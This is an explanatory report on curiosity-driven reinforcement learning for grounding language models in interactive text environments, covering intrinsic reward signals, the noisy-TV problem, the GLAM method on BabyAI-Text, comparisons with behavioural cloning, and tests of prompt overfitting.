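# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning for grounding large language models in interactive environments

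## Grounding, reinforcement learning and curiosity: the basic ideas

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for learning about its surroundings as well as for completing tasks. Researchers now apply the method to large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in text written by people. They aim to ground the model, which means bringing its use of words into line with how a particular environment behaves. The environment can be a video game, a text adventure, a website or a robot's workplace. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and sometimes rewards. Researchers ask whether acting in an environment reduces a model's errors about how that environment works, and whether curiosity adds anything that the same amount of ordinary experience would not.

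Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) show this kind of error in the video game Minecraft in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, how to obtain an iron nugget. Players craft nuggets from an iron ingot, and the agent already carried two ingots. The model planned to dig down and mine a nugget, which does not work. After the attempt failed, it wrote a fluent diagnosis that the agent had no iron ore to mine, although the inventory in its prompt listed two pieces. Given the options of mining, crafting and smelting, it chose mining again. For charcoal, which players make by burning logs in a furnace, the model listed eight oak logs as the only requirement and gave the same list again after it was shown that this had failed.

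### What next-word training leaves out

Two hand-picked cases from a small model would prove little, but larger models make such errors too. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on transitions from 31 text games in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* A transition consists of a state, the action taken and the state that followed. GPT-4 was given the complete state and the action, and in most conditions the game's rules, and had to write out the next state. When something changed, it was right at most 59.9% of the time. Its best accuracy was 77.1% on the direct effects of an action (someone turns on the tap, so the tap is on) and 49.7% on what the environment then does by itself (the cup under the tap fills).

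*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models still made many errors when predicting what happens next in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next observation exactly in 64.7% of cases and GPT-5 in 35.1%. Three examples in the prompt raised these figures to 77.0% and 67.1%. The test counts a correct answer in different words as wrong, so part of the original shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the format. Much smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters, outperformed both, scoring above 99% after training on recorded transitions from the same game. The comparison favors the small models, because they could learn the game's exact phrasing from 40,000 recorded episodes.

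The training objective explains a good deal of this. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, next-word training adjusts a model to maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

No term in the sum depends on whether an action works, so the training gives no direct incentive to solve problems in an environment. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) list this lack of incentive as the first of three causes of poor grounding.

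The second cause of these gaps is that a model learning from text cannot intervene in the environment. Suppose that in a thousand stories a lamp is lit whenever somebody stands near a lever. The lever might control the lamp, or a caretaker might light it whenever visitors come. Pulling the lever in an empty room would distinguish the two explanations, but a model that only reads the stories cannot do that. The text may contain a report of such an experiment, which is why language models know as much physics as they do. Gaps remain where nobody wrote the result down, or where the current environment differs from the ones people wrote about.

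The third cause is that the model does not learn from data its own actions produce. Guides to Minecraft mostly describe what works, and a model that acts badly soon reaches situations that competent writers had no reason to describe. Such situations are common. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that 43.2% of the actions Qwen2.5-7B took in ALFWorld, before any training there, were invalid given what the model had just observed.

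In such an environment, the agent needs a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes the state visible to the agent and a candidate action, and returns a description of the next state. It estimates $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. A language model can serve as a text world model because the input and output are both text. But a language model that predicts text well in general may not estimate this probability well.

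### Linking words to things, and words to consequences

The word "grounding" also has an older and broader use. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, never to the things they refer to. This is the symbol grounding problem. *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Romac, 2026) starts from it and notes that most attempts to solve it for language models have added images. Training on images with captions links the word "lever" to what levers look like. Researchers call this direct grounding.

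Carta and colleagues use the term "functional grounding" for the alignment of a model's internal handling of words with the dynamics of an environment, so that the model can predict events there, control them and reach goals. A model can learn to connect words to images and still lack this kind of grounding. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model trained on both images and text, still tried to mine iron nuggets. Romac argues that functional grounding does not require perception. An environment that accepts typed commands and returns typed descriptions is enough, as long as it has its own dynamics, against which the model's expectations can turn out wrong. Much of the research uses text worlds because a model in them does not have to interpret images but still has to know what its actions do.

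Functional grounding is relative to an environment. If a modified version of Minecraft let players dig up iron nuggets, the plan that failed above would be correct there, and a model grounded in the ordinary game would be wrong. The definition also combines abilities that an agent can have separately. An agent can learn to find the mug by opening every drawer without being able to predict what any drawer contains. A rise in task success is therefore only indirect evidence that a model makes fewer errors about its world, and testing its predictions gives more direct evidence.

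### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. In the standard account, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the environment at step $t$ is in a state $s_t$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$. Often the agent receives only a partial observation of the state: in ALFWorld, the description of a room omits what is inside a closed drawer. (Many papers write $s$ for both, and so do the formulas below.) The rule that gives a probability to each possible action is the policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the sum of later rewards

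$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1},$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Developers already use reinforcement learning to train language models to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. In the usual formulation, each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and the next state is the text so far with that token added, so the transition is completely predictable. An interactive environment adds an outer loop, in which the model completes a command, such as "open the drawer", and the environment responds according to rules the model does not know. The model can encounter facts in this loop that its training text did not contain. GLAM, the method of Carta and colleagues, trains a language model in this outer loop.

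Several of the experiments train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more probable if it led to a higher return than a learned estimate, and less probable if it led to a lower one. It also clips each update to limit how much one batch of experience can change the policy.

The agent therefore needs some reward to learn from. An extrinsic reward is a score from the environment or its designer for completing a task, and it is often sparse, or zero at almost every step. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) used a navigation task in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors and a single reward of 1 for finding a vest. Even an ideal route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that never reaches the vest receives only zeros, which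 give the algorithm no basis for favoring one action over another.

Acting at random is an inefficient way to explore. In a text world with six commands, if exactly one sequence of ten commands solves a task, random choice finds it about once in 60 million attempts ($6^{10}$). A language model starts with better odds because its training makes sensible commands more probable than silly ones, but these probabilities can also limit its exploration. A model that gives high probability to mining iron nuggets will keep mining and seldom try the crafting that would reveal the right recipe.

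### Five ways to put a number on curiosity

An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own learning or experience, with no task attached. It can stand alone or supplement the extrinsic reward,

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}},$$

where $\beta$ sets its weight. The learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. What differs between methods is the formula for $r_t^{\text{int}}$, and the formula decides where the agent goes.

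The oldest formula is prediction error. The agent trains a world model as it goes along and earns a reward wherever the model predicts badly:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = -\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent earns no reward for an outcome to which its model gave probability 1, and a large reward for one to which it gave a probability near 0. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the expected effect, which a companion paper from the same year had already set out. The agent seeks situations that its model predicts badly, the model improves there, the reward fades, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. Pathak and colleagues applied the idea to agents that take images as input. Their reward is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state, measured in a compressed representation of the image instead of in its pixels.

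Schmidhuber's own proposal in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* was to reward improvement in place of error. If $L$ is the expected prediction error for a given situation, the agent earns

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}},$$

the drop in $L$ that one more observation brings about. This is learning progress. Schmidhuber tried it in a simulated world of 100 states whose reactions were partly fixed and partly random, and compared it with random exploration. With learning progress as the reward, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster. The world was tiny and random search was the only rival, but the reason for the gain was visible: the agent spent its time in the states where its model could still improve.

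Progress need not concern prediction. In a 2007 typology, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan separated knowledge-based motivation, which, in the summary that *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* gives, measures how well an agent can model its environment, from competence-based motivation, which measures how well it can reach goals. If $C_t(g)$ is the agent's success rate at a goal $g$ at time $t$, competence progress over the last $k$ steps is

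$$LP_t(g) = C_t(g) - C_{t-k}(g).$$

Absolute learning progress, $|LP_t(g)|$, also counts declines in competence, so the agent returns to goals it has begun to forget. Competence-based learning progress suits an autotelic agent, one that sets, chooses and pursues its own goals, because the agent can use it to decide which goal to practise next.

Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown rules of the environment and $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen so far. Then

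$$r_t^{\text{int}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\,p(\theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\,\big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if beliefs stay the same and grows as they shift. The attraction is that an agent can work out the expected gain before it acts, and so choose the most informative experiment. The cost is that it must keep a probability distribution over possible rules, which for a large neural network it can only approximate. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, who also propose criteria for calling a language-model agent curious, describe the field's history as a move from surprise to learning progress and then to formal versions such as this one. Schmidhuber is one of the co-authors.

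Novelty signals need no world model. The simplest of them count visits: if the agent has been in state $s$ a total of $N(s)$ times, it earns

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

A relative of counting looks at the whole spread of states that a policy reaches. With $d^{\pi}(s)$ as the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the agent maximises the state entropy

$$H(d^{\pi}) = -\sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \log d^{\pi}(s),$$

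which is highest when it visits all states equally often. Neither formula asks whether the agent learned anything from the visit.

Empowerment, finally, measures influence. For a state $s$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action $A$ can carry about the resulting state $S'$. An agent locked in a cupboard has almost none, since everything it does leaves it in the cupboard. At a junction with four open doors it has more. Unlike the knowledge-based signals, empowerment does not fade as the agent learns. It describes the agent's position, whatever the agent already understands.

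### The lamp, the screen and the noisy television

A small example shows how these signals differ. A room contains a lamp that always responds to a lever and a screen that shows one of two pictures at random, each equally likely. The agent tries each device three times and updates its world model between tries. For the lamp, the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.25 on the first try, 0.5 on the second and 0.9 on the third. For the screen, no model can do better than 0.5. Errors are measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

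| Visit | Lamp: probability of the true outcome | Lamp: error | Lamp: progress | Screen: error | Screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 | – | 0.69 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0 |

With prediction error as its reward, the agent at first prefers the lamp. On the second visit it earns the same from the lamp and the screen, although it is halfway to understanding the lamp and can never predict the screen. By the third visit it earns more than six times as much from the screen, and this never changes, so it ends up watching the coin toss. With learning progress as its reward, the agent earns 0.69 and then 0.59 (computed before rounding) from the lamp and nothing from the screen. Once it can predict the lamp almost perfectly, that reward disappears too, and the agent is free to explore elsewhere.

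An agent rewarded for prediction error tends to keep watching anything random, which is known as the noisy-TV problem. Schmidhuber identified the flaw in 1991, and the name comes from a later example of a television showing white noise. Pathak and colleagues add the more natural example of leaves moving in a breeze. They also point out that counting visits does not prevent the problem. A screen with two pictures soon stops being new, but every frame of white noise is a state the agent has never seen.

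Information gain and empowerment both favour the lamp. If the agent already knows that the coin is fair, another toss doesn't change its beliefs, so the information gain is zero. Empowerment is zero at the screen because the agent's actions don't affect the picture. At the lamp, empowerment is one bit, or 0.69 nats, because the agent controls whether the lamp lights up by pulling or not pulling the lever.

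Pathak and colleagues tried to fix prediction error as a curiosity reward by changing what the agent predicts. They trained a network to look at two successive images and predict the action taken between them. The network needs to keep only the image features relevant to the agent's actions, and the curiosity reward measures error on those features alone, so it ignores things like leaves moving in the wind. The method fails if the agent can switch on random noise, because the noise then depends on the agent's actions and the network keeps it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) gave agents a remote control for a noisy television in a maze, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the result as proof of this weakness.

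*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measures the problem in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a fresh pattern of 200 coin tosses at every visit. It tests how well the agent's world model predicts the other half after 35,000 steps. With Schmidhuber's first 1991 signal, which rewards prediction error, the average error on those learnable cells was 7.11, about as high as the 7.07 that no amount of training can remove on the random cells. With the second signal, which rewards improvement, it was 2.94. The agent starts on the random side of a grid built to contain the trap, so the results show how bad the failure can be but give little evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary environments.

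Learning progress is hard to measure. The table gives exact probabilities, but a real agent sees only single outcomes and has to estimate its error from them. If its model gives one picture on the screen probability 0.6, the measured error jumps between 0.51 and 0.92 depending on the toss, and a lucky run looks like progress. Averaging over many visits removes this false progress but makes the signal slower. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they modified prediction error instead. Learning progress also fails at first to identify difficult things that the model can learn. If the model will improve only after fifty visits, it shows zero progress for the first forty-nine, just as it would for a coin toss. Schmidhuber's algorithm takes some of its actions at random, so the agent may still return to such places.

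### Which part of the system learns

All of these signals predate language models, which can be used with them in more than one role. In ELLM, the language model suggests goals to a separate agent. In OMNI, it judges which tasks are interesting enough for such an agent to practise, and in Motif, its preferences between described events become the agent's reward. The separate agent may learn its environment very well, but the language model's own predictions, including its errors, don't change. They also didn't change in early robotics systems that used a language model as a planner. One of these systems, SayCan, needed an external function to re-rank the model's suggestions according to what the robot could do, and Carta and colleagues attribute that need to the lack of grounding through interaction.

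This report covers the other arrangement, in which the language model itself acts or predicts, observes the result and changes. The change is usually to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but it can also be to text that the model writes, revises and consults later. Lee and colleagues' remedy for the iron-nugget error falls just outside this scope, because the corrections are stored outside the language model and made by a fixed procedure. Their agent keeps a graph of which items require which others and a tally of which actions have failed, and the procedure corrects both after each attempt. Without the graph and the tally, the model would plan to mine iron nuggets as before. In a text-based cooking game, this agent completed every task, against 75% for the same language model when it had to correct itself from feedback in its prompt.

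## GLAM: a language model learns by acting in a text world

Carta and colleagues built GLAM (Grounded LAnguage Models) to ground a language model through online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from experience it gathers during training. The language model serves as the policy, and training updates its weights using a reward for finishing tasks. GLAM has no curiosity signal, so its results show what a model can learn from ordinary experience with an extrinsic reward, and they are the baseline a curiosity method has to improve on.

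### Turning a language model into a policy

At each step, a program writes the model a prompt that lists the allowed commands, the goal, and the latest three observations with the two commands between them. The prompt ends where the next command belongs. The older observations act as a short memory. The agent sees only what is in front of it, so a ball disappears from the description once the agent turns away.

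If the model wrote freely, it might produce something that the environment does not accept. Carta and colleagues had it score the allowed commands instead. A command $a$ is a string of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and its score is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives those tokens after the prompt $p$:

$$\mathrm{LP}(a \mid p) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(w_j \mid p, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1}).$$

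A softmax then turns the scores into a policy:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{LP}(a \mid p)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\mathrm{LP}(a' \mid p)}}.$$

The 2023 paper prints plain probabilities instead of their logarithms in the denominator's exponent, which Romac corrects in his thesis. Because the exponential undoes the logarithm, the probability of choosing a command is its share of the total probability that the model assigns to all allowed commands.

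Suppose the goal is to reach a green ball that lies two steps to the left, and the environment allows only two commands. With invented numbers, the scoring looks like this:

| Command | First token | Second token | Product | Sum of logs | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.81 | 0.75 |
| go forward | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.25 |

The agent samples a command according to these probabilities, so it turns left three times in four. The model gave "go" a higher probability than "turn" as the first word, but the agent samples based on the probability of the whole command.

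It is not quite certain that the experiments used this rule. In an appendix to the conference version, Carta and colleagues describe another, which divides each command's probability by the largest and exponentiates the result. In the example, this gives 0.66 and 0.34. With six commands, it could never give any command more than about 0.35, however high the model's probability for that command. *Lamorel*, the group's released code library, returns log-probabilities, which the first rule needs.

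Summing over tokens also penalises long commands. Three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each multiply to 0.064, while two tokens at 0.3 each multiply to 0.09, so the shorter command scores higher even though each of its tokens is less likely. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, which presents a similar method called TWOSOME, proposes using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which gives the longer command 0.4 and the shorter one 0.3. Romac adopts this remedy in later experiments.

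A more usual design would replace the model's word outputs with a new output layer that has one unit per command. Carta and colleagues tried this with the same pretrained model, and it needed about 250,000 steps to overtake networks with no pretraining. Scoring commands as text avoids that delay, because the model can use its pretrained knowledge of the words from the first step. It takes more computation, though, because the model must run once for every command. With six commands and 32 parallel copies of the environment, that is 192 evaluations per step. The experiments took almost 19,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips, although the model was small by 2023 standards.

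### How the reward changes the model

The environment pays nothing until the agent completes its task. If the agent finishes after $N$ steps out of a maximum of $H$, it receives

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{N}{H},$$

which Carta and colleagues multiply by 20 during training. An agent that needs half the allowed time earns $20 \times 0.55 = 11$.

PPO needs an estimate to compare this with. A value head supplies it: a small extra network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs one number, the return it expects from there. Say the value head predicted 8 when the agent turned left, and the return came to 11 (leaving out the discount). The difference, $A = 3$, is the advantage of that command. PPO then adjusts the weights to increase

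$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the command's new probability divided by its old one. Because of the clip, the update gains nothing from raising "turn left" beyond $1.2 \times 0.75 = 0.90$ on the strength of this batch.

The command's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so each update adjusts all the weights of the language model. To make "turn left" more likely here, training has to change how the model continues a text that describes the goal as being to the left. Any functional grounding happens in these updates. Each update uses 1,280 transitions, 40 from each copy of the environment, and a run of 1.5 million steps includes about 1,170 updates.

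### BabyAI-Text

Carta and colleagues needed an environment simple enough to run millions of times with a language model, so they adapted BabyAI, a grid world that other researchers designed to study how agents learn to follow instructions. Their version, BabyAI-Text, replaces the grid with sentences, so the agent reads that a yellow box is "2 steps left and 1 step forward". The objects are keys, balls, boxes and doors in six colours. The six commands are turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Each episode takes place in a new room with eight objects irrelevant to the task.

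The agent has five types of task: go to an object, pick one up, put one next to another, pick one up and go to another in the stated order, and unlock a door. Unlocking a door requires a key of the door's colour and the command "toggle", neither of which appears in any instruction.

The model was Flan-T5, an open model with 780 million parameters that Google had trained to follow instructions. Before GLAM training, it completed 11% of the mixed tasks, compared with 15% for random commands. With GLAM, its average success rate over four training runs reached 80% within 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000.

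None of the other agents came close in 1.5 million steps. Two of them read the same text and stayed below 0.2. One was a network of about a million parameters, of a kind common in text games, and the other had Flan-T5's architecture but kept only the word embeddings from its pretraining. A third agent received the grid as tables of numbers, which are easier to learn from, and almost reached 0.4.

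GLAM's success depended heavily on pretraining. Adding six useless commands, including "sleep" and "think", to the three useful ones slowed the other agents' learning but not GLAM's. When the task was to reach something, Flan-T5 gave navigation commands a high probability from the start. A smaller version, with 80 million parameters, learned far less well. GLAM corrected and sharpened a policy the model already partly had, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform where the model's expectations don't help.

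The average success rate of 0.9 also overstates the agent's ability, because easy tasks end sooner and so more of them finish in each batch and count toward the average. The agent mastered going to objects and picking them up, and it improved at putting them side by side, but it succeeded on only 23% of the tasks with two steps in a set order. If the five task types had counted equally, the average would have been below 0.85 even with perfect scores on the other four, which the agent did not achieve because it never found a reliable way to open the door.

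### Which changes the agent survived

Carta and colleagues then changed the environment's vocabulary or its tasks and tested the agent without further training. The scores are success rates. Every row except the last uses the full mix of tasks or a new combination of them.

| Change | GLAM | Flan-T5 before training | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Other nouns ("chair" for "key") | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
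| Invented names ("faze dax" for "red key") | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for commands ("move ahead" for "go forward") | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| New combination: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Go to" task in French | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Giving objects new names hardly affected the agent's performance. (The paper's main text reports a 13% drop for invented names, which does not match the 0.88 in its appendix.) Carta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has grounded the words for positions and distances, rather than just memorising what to do about red keys. That seems right within limits, but the test is easy because the invented name appears in both the goal and the observation. The agent can match the two strings and read off the location without knowing what a "dax" is.

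When the commands were given new names, the agent's score fell sharply, to 0.12. Carta and colleagues point out that this is still better than the untrained model's score, and they infer that grounding a word also helps with its synonyms. But choosing commands at random scored slightly higher than 0.12, and the interval around the agent's score runs from 0 to 0.24. Their other explanation, that the agent overfit to the exact wording of the commands, is more natural. Romac later found a similar weakness when only the prompt's layout changed.

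The agent did far worse than chance in French, although its success rate on the same task in English was 0.99. Flan-T5 could translate simple French sentences, so it had the vocabulary. It scored just as badly in French before training, so GLAM neither caused the failure nor fixed it. Another test translated only the commands and left the room descriptions in English. The untrained model scored 0.26 and the trained one 0.15, so training in English seems to have hurt performance on this test.

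The agent failed on the new combination because it had barely learned to handle two-step instructions, and to pick up a second object it must first drop the one it holds. It did a little better when the instruction gave the steps in order ("pick up the ball, then go to the box", 0.22) than when it reversed them with "after" (0.17). With only two training runs per test, that difference may be noise.

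In BabyAI-Text, "move ahead" and "go forward" have the same consequences. If training had tied those consequences to the meaning of the words, some of what the model learned about one phrase should have carried over to the other, even if that was not enough to master every relabelled version of the environment.

### Acting against imitation

GLAM's agent saw the results of its own actions. Behavioural cloning, which would take less compute, trains a policy to imitate recorded actions without acting itself. For a language model, this means more next-word training on a record of good play. If it worked as well as GLAM's method, there would be much less reason to train through interaction.

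Carta and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with behavioural cloning on the "go to" task alone. The GLAM agent practised for 400,000 steps. One clone learned from 400,000 transitions generated by BabyAI's built-in bot, which never fails, and another learned from 400,000 generated by the trained GLAM agent.

| Agent | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.004 |
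| Clone of the perfect bot | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |
| Clone of the GLAM agent | 0.69 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Random commands | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.05 |

The GLAM agent, which learned by practice, did better than a clone trained to copy a perfect bot. Like guides to Minecraft, the bot's record probably contains no examples of recovering from mistakes, so one mistake by the clone tends to lead to another. The GLAM agent makes many mistakes during training and learns from their consequences.

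The second column is less convincing. Carta and colleagues write that invented words affect their agent less than the bot's clone, but the drops differ only slightly, at 0.08 and 0.10. The clone of the GLAM agent did not drop at all, though it also learned by copying rather than acting. If protection against unfamiliar names came from acting, that clone's score should have fallen too. Something about the two sets of recordings may explain the difference better than the contrast between acting and copying.

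The numbers also seem to come from two training runs per method. The intervals imply scores of about 0.81 and 0.83 for GLAM's runs and about 0.70 and 0.76 for the bot's clones. If the methods were equally good, both GLAM runs would score higher than both clones one time in six by chance.

The GLAM agent not only acted for itself but also received rewards, and the clones did neither. The training settings differed too. Cloning made one pass through its data, with a learning rate 500 times GLAM's, while PPO made four passes over each batch. Carta and colleagues took these settings from earlier work and did not tune PPO's. The gap of 0.09 is small enough for such choices to matter.

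Romac concludes that active learning through interaction is essential for functional grounding. One navigation task in one environment is too little evidence for such a broad claim, although an older result is consistent with it. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science, language models trained by cloning did worse than a much smaller network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Flan-T5 learned something from practice that it did not learn from cloning, but we don't know how general the effect is or which part of practice produced it.

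### What later studies add

More recent systems often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) splits the agent into three policies: one picks subgoals, one picks actions and one keeps a running record of progress. It starts all three with cloning, on the grounds that reinforcement learning alone often needs too much experience in environments with unusual commands and observations. Cloning alone already beat the existing methods in its comparison, so imitation can work well if the demonstrations are rich enough. These demonstrations included subgoals and progress notes, which gave the clones much more to learn from than the bare commands of BabyAI's bot.

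Adding reinforcement learning after imitation does not always help much. Romac cites 2025 work by Zhai and colleagues that trained models with image inputs using both cloning and PPO, but reported only limited gains in the models' abilities.

A third option lies between copying and learning from reward. In online imitation the learner acts for itself, and an expert gives feedback on what it does. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compares this with cloning, where the learner never leaves the expert's data. With $\pi_E$ for the expert, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for a response, cloning minimises

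$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

an average over what the expert writes. On-policy distillation, a common form of online imitation, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_E(y \mid x)\big],$$

an average over what the learner writes.

The usual argument for the online version is that cloning lets mistakes accumulate. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* identifies a separate advantage, which arises when no setting of the learner's weights can reproduce the expert exactly. Cloning then pushes the learner to cover everything the expert might do, even if that means giving some probability to things the expert would avoid. The online objective instead penalises the learner for responses to which the expert gives low probability.

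This matters for the BabyAI-Text comparison, where the clone of the perfect bot fell well short of the bot. Flan-T5 may have been unable to copy the bot exactly from three observations at a time. If so, some of GLAM's lead could come from training on its own behaviour rather than from the reward. Carta and colleagues could have separated the two effects by adding an agent that acts for itself while the bot corrects each move, but they did not.

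Later results on the failures with new wording and new tasks are somewhat more encouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests how well language-model agents transfer what they learn by reinforcement learning, both to harder or easier tasks in the same environment and to environments with different background knowledge, observations and commands. The agents generalised well within one environment, and training on easy tasks before hard ones helped further. Training in several environments improved transfer substantially. Agents trained in one environment after another could also learn the new one without losing their skill in the old, which Carta and colleagues had left as an open question. GLAM's trouble with "move ahead" may therefore be due in good part to training in a single world with the same six commands.

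### What a reward for finishing tasks leaves out

GLAM cannot choose what to explore. The environment picks each task at random, and the agent tries new things only because it samples its commands from a probability distribution. PPO adds a small bonus for keeping that distribution spread out, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent learns anything from a command.

For reaching a ball, this was enough, because Flan-T5 already leaned towards sensible commands and soon stumbled on a reward. The locked door shows the limit. The agent has to find the right key, pick it up, carry it to the door and toggle, and it earns nothing for getting three quarters of the way. When Carta and colleagues tracked the probabilities that the model gave to commands in a few fixed situations, they found no sign that it had connected the door with a key. They suggest that the training was too short, and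 a longer run might have succeeded. An intrinsic reward could have paid the agent for discoveries along the way, but they did not try one. (SAC-GLAM, a later variant, gets more out of sparse rewards by reusing old experience and relabelling failed attempts with goals that the agent did reach.)

GLAM's tests count completed tasks, so they also don't directly measure whether the model gets better at predicting its environment. The value head predicts only future reward, and it could do so accurately without predicting what the agent will see next.

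In the experiment that comes closest, Carta and colleagues swapped the two turning commands, so that "turn left" rotated the agent to the right. This made Flan-T5's prior knowledge wrong, much as Qwen's was about iron nuggets. The agent did worse than usual at the very beginning, but then learned the task about as fast as in the normal environment. Experience overrode what the model had read about left and right, at least in its choice of commands. But the agent could manage that by learning to issue "turn right" whenever the ball is on the left, without being able to predict where the ball will be after the turn.

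## Tests of what a grounded model knows about its world

Experience in an environment can help a language model choose commands that reach more goals, give a higher probability to what really happens after an action, or better answer questions about the environment. The experiments with GLAM measured only how well the model acted.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), a team that included five of GLAM's six authors, trained several models with GLAM's method and tested what the training had changed. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, used two text worlds. BabyAI-Text mostly requires navigation, while in TWC-Medium, common sense about households helps the agent tidy a room by putting two or three objects where they belong. The main models were Flan-T5 with 78 million and 780 million parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion.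 They trained each model for 500,000 steps, with five runs per setting.

### The same task in different words

Aissi and colleagues wrote four prompts that contain the same information. One puts the allowed commands, the goal, the observation and the inventory on separate lines. Another changes their order, a third wraps each part in HTML-style tags, and the last states everything in ordinary prose. An agent that has learned how the room works should succeed about equally often with all four. The table gives success rates from Romac's thesis for the larger Flan-T5, which trained only on the version with separate lines.

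| Environment | Training | Separate lines | Reordered | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWC-Medium | Before | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| TWC-Medium | After | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| BabyAI-Text | Before | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| BabyAI-Text | After | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Aissi and colleagues call this prompt overfitting. It also affects bigger models. LLaMA with seven billion parameters scored 0.90 in TWC-Medium with the prompt it had trained on and between 0.72 and 0.79 with the others. In one episode, an agent given the tagged prompt alternated between the same two actions four times before it got on with the task.

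They conclude that the training made only superficial changes, but the table supports a weaker claim. In TWC-Medium, the agent scored 0.70 even with the worst rewording, against 0.36 before training, so it kept more than half of its improvement. It kept less in BabyAI-Text, where it lost most of the improvement with the tagged prompt. The smallest Flan-T5 kept none of its improvement there with either the reordered or the prose version.

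Training on varied prompts makes the agent more consistent. The larger Flan-T5, when trained on all four prompts, scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on each of them in TWC-Medium, below the 0.98 of the agent trained on only one.

### Wording and content inside the model

In the second test, Aissi and colleagues examined the vector of numbers that the model computes from the prompt just before it chooses a command. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If the vector mainly encodes the situation, one room described in two wordings should give similar vectors, more similar than those for two different rooms described in the same wording.

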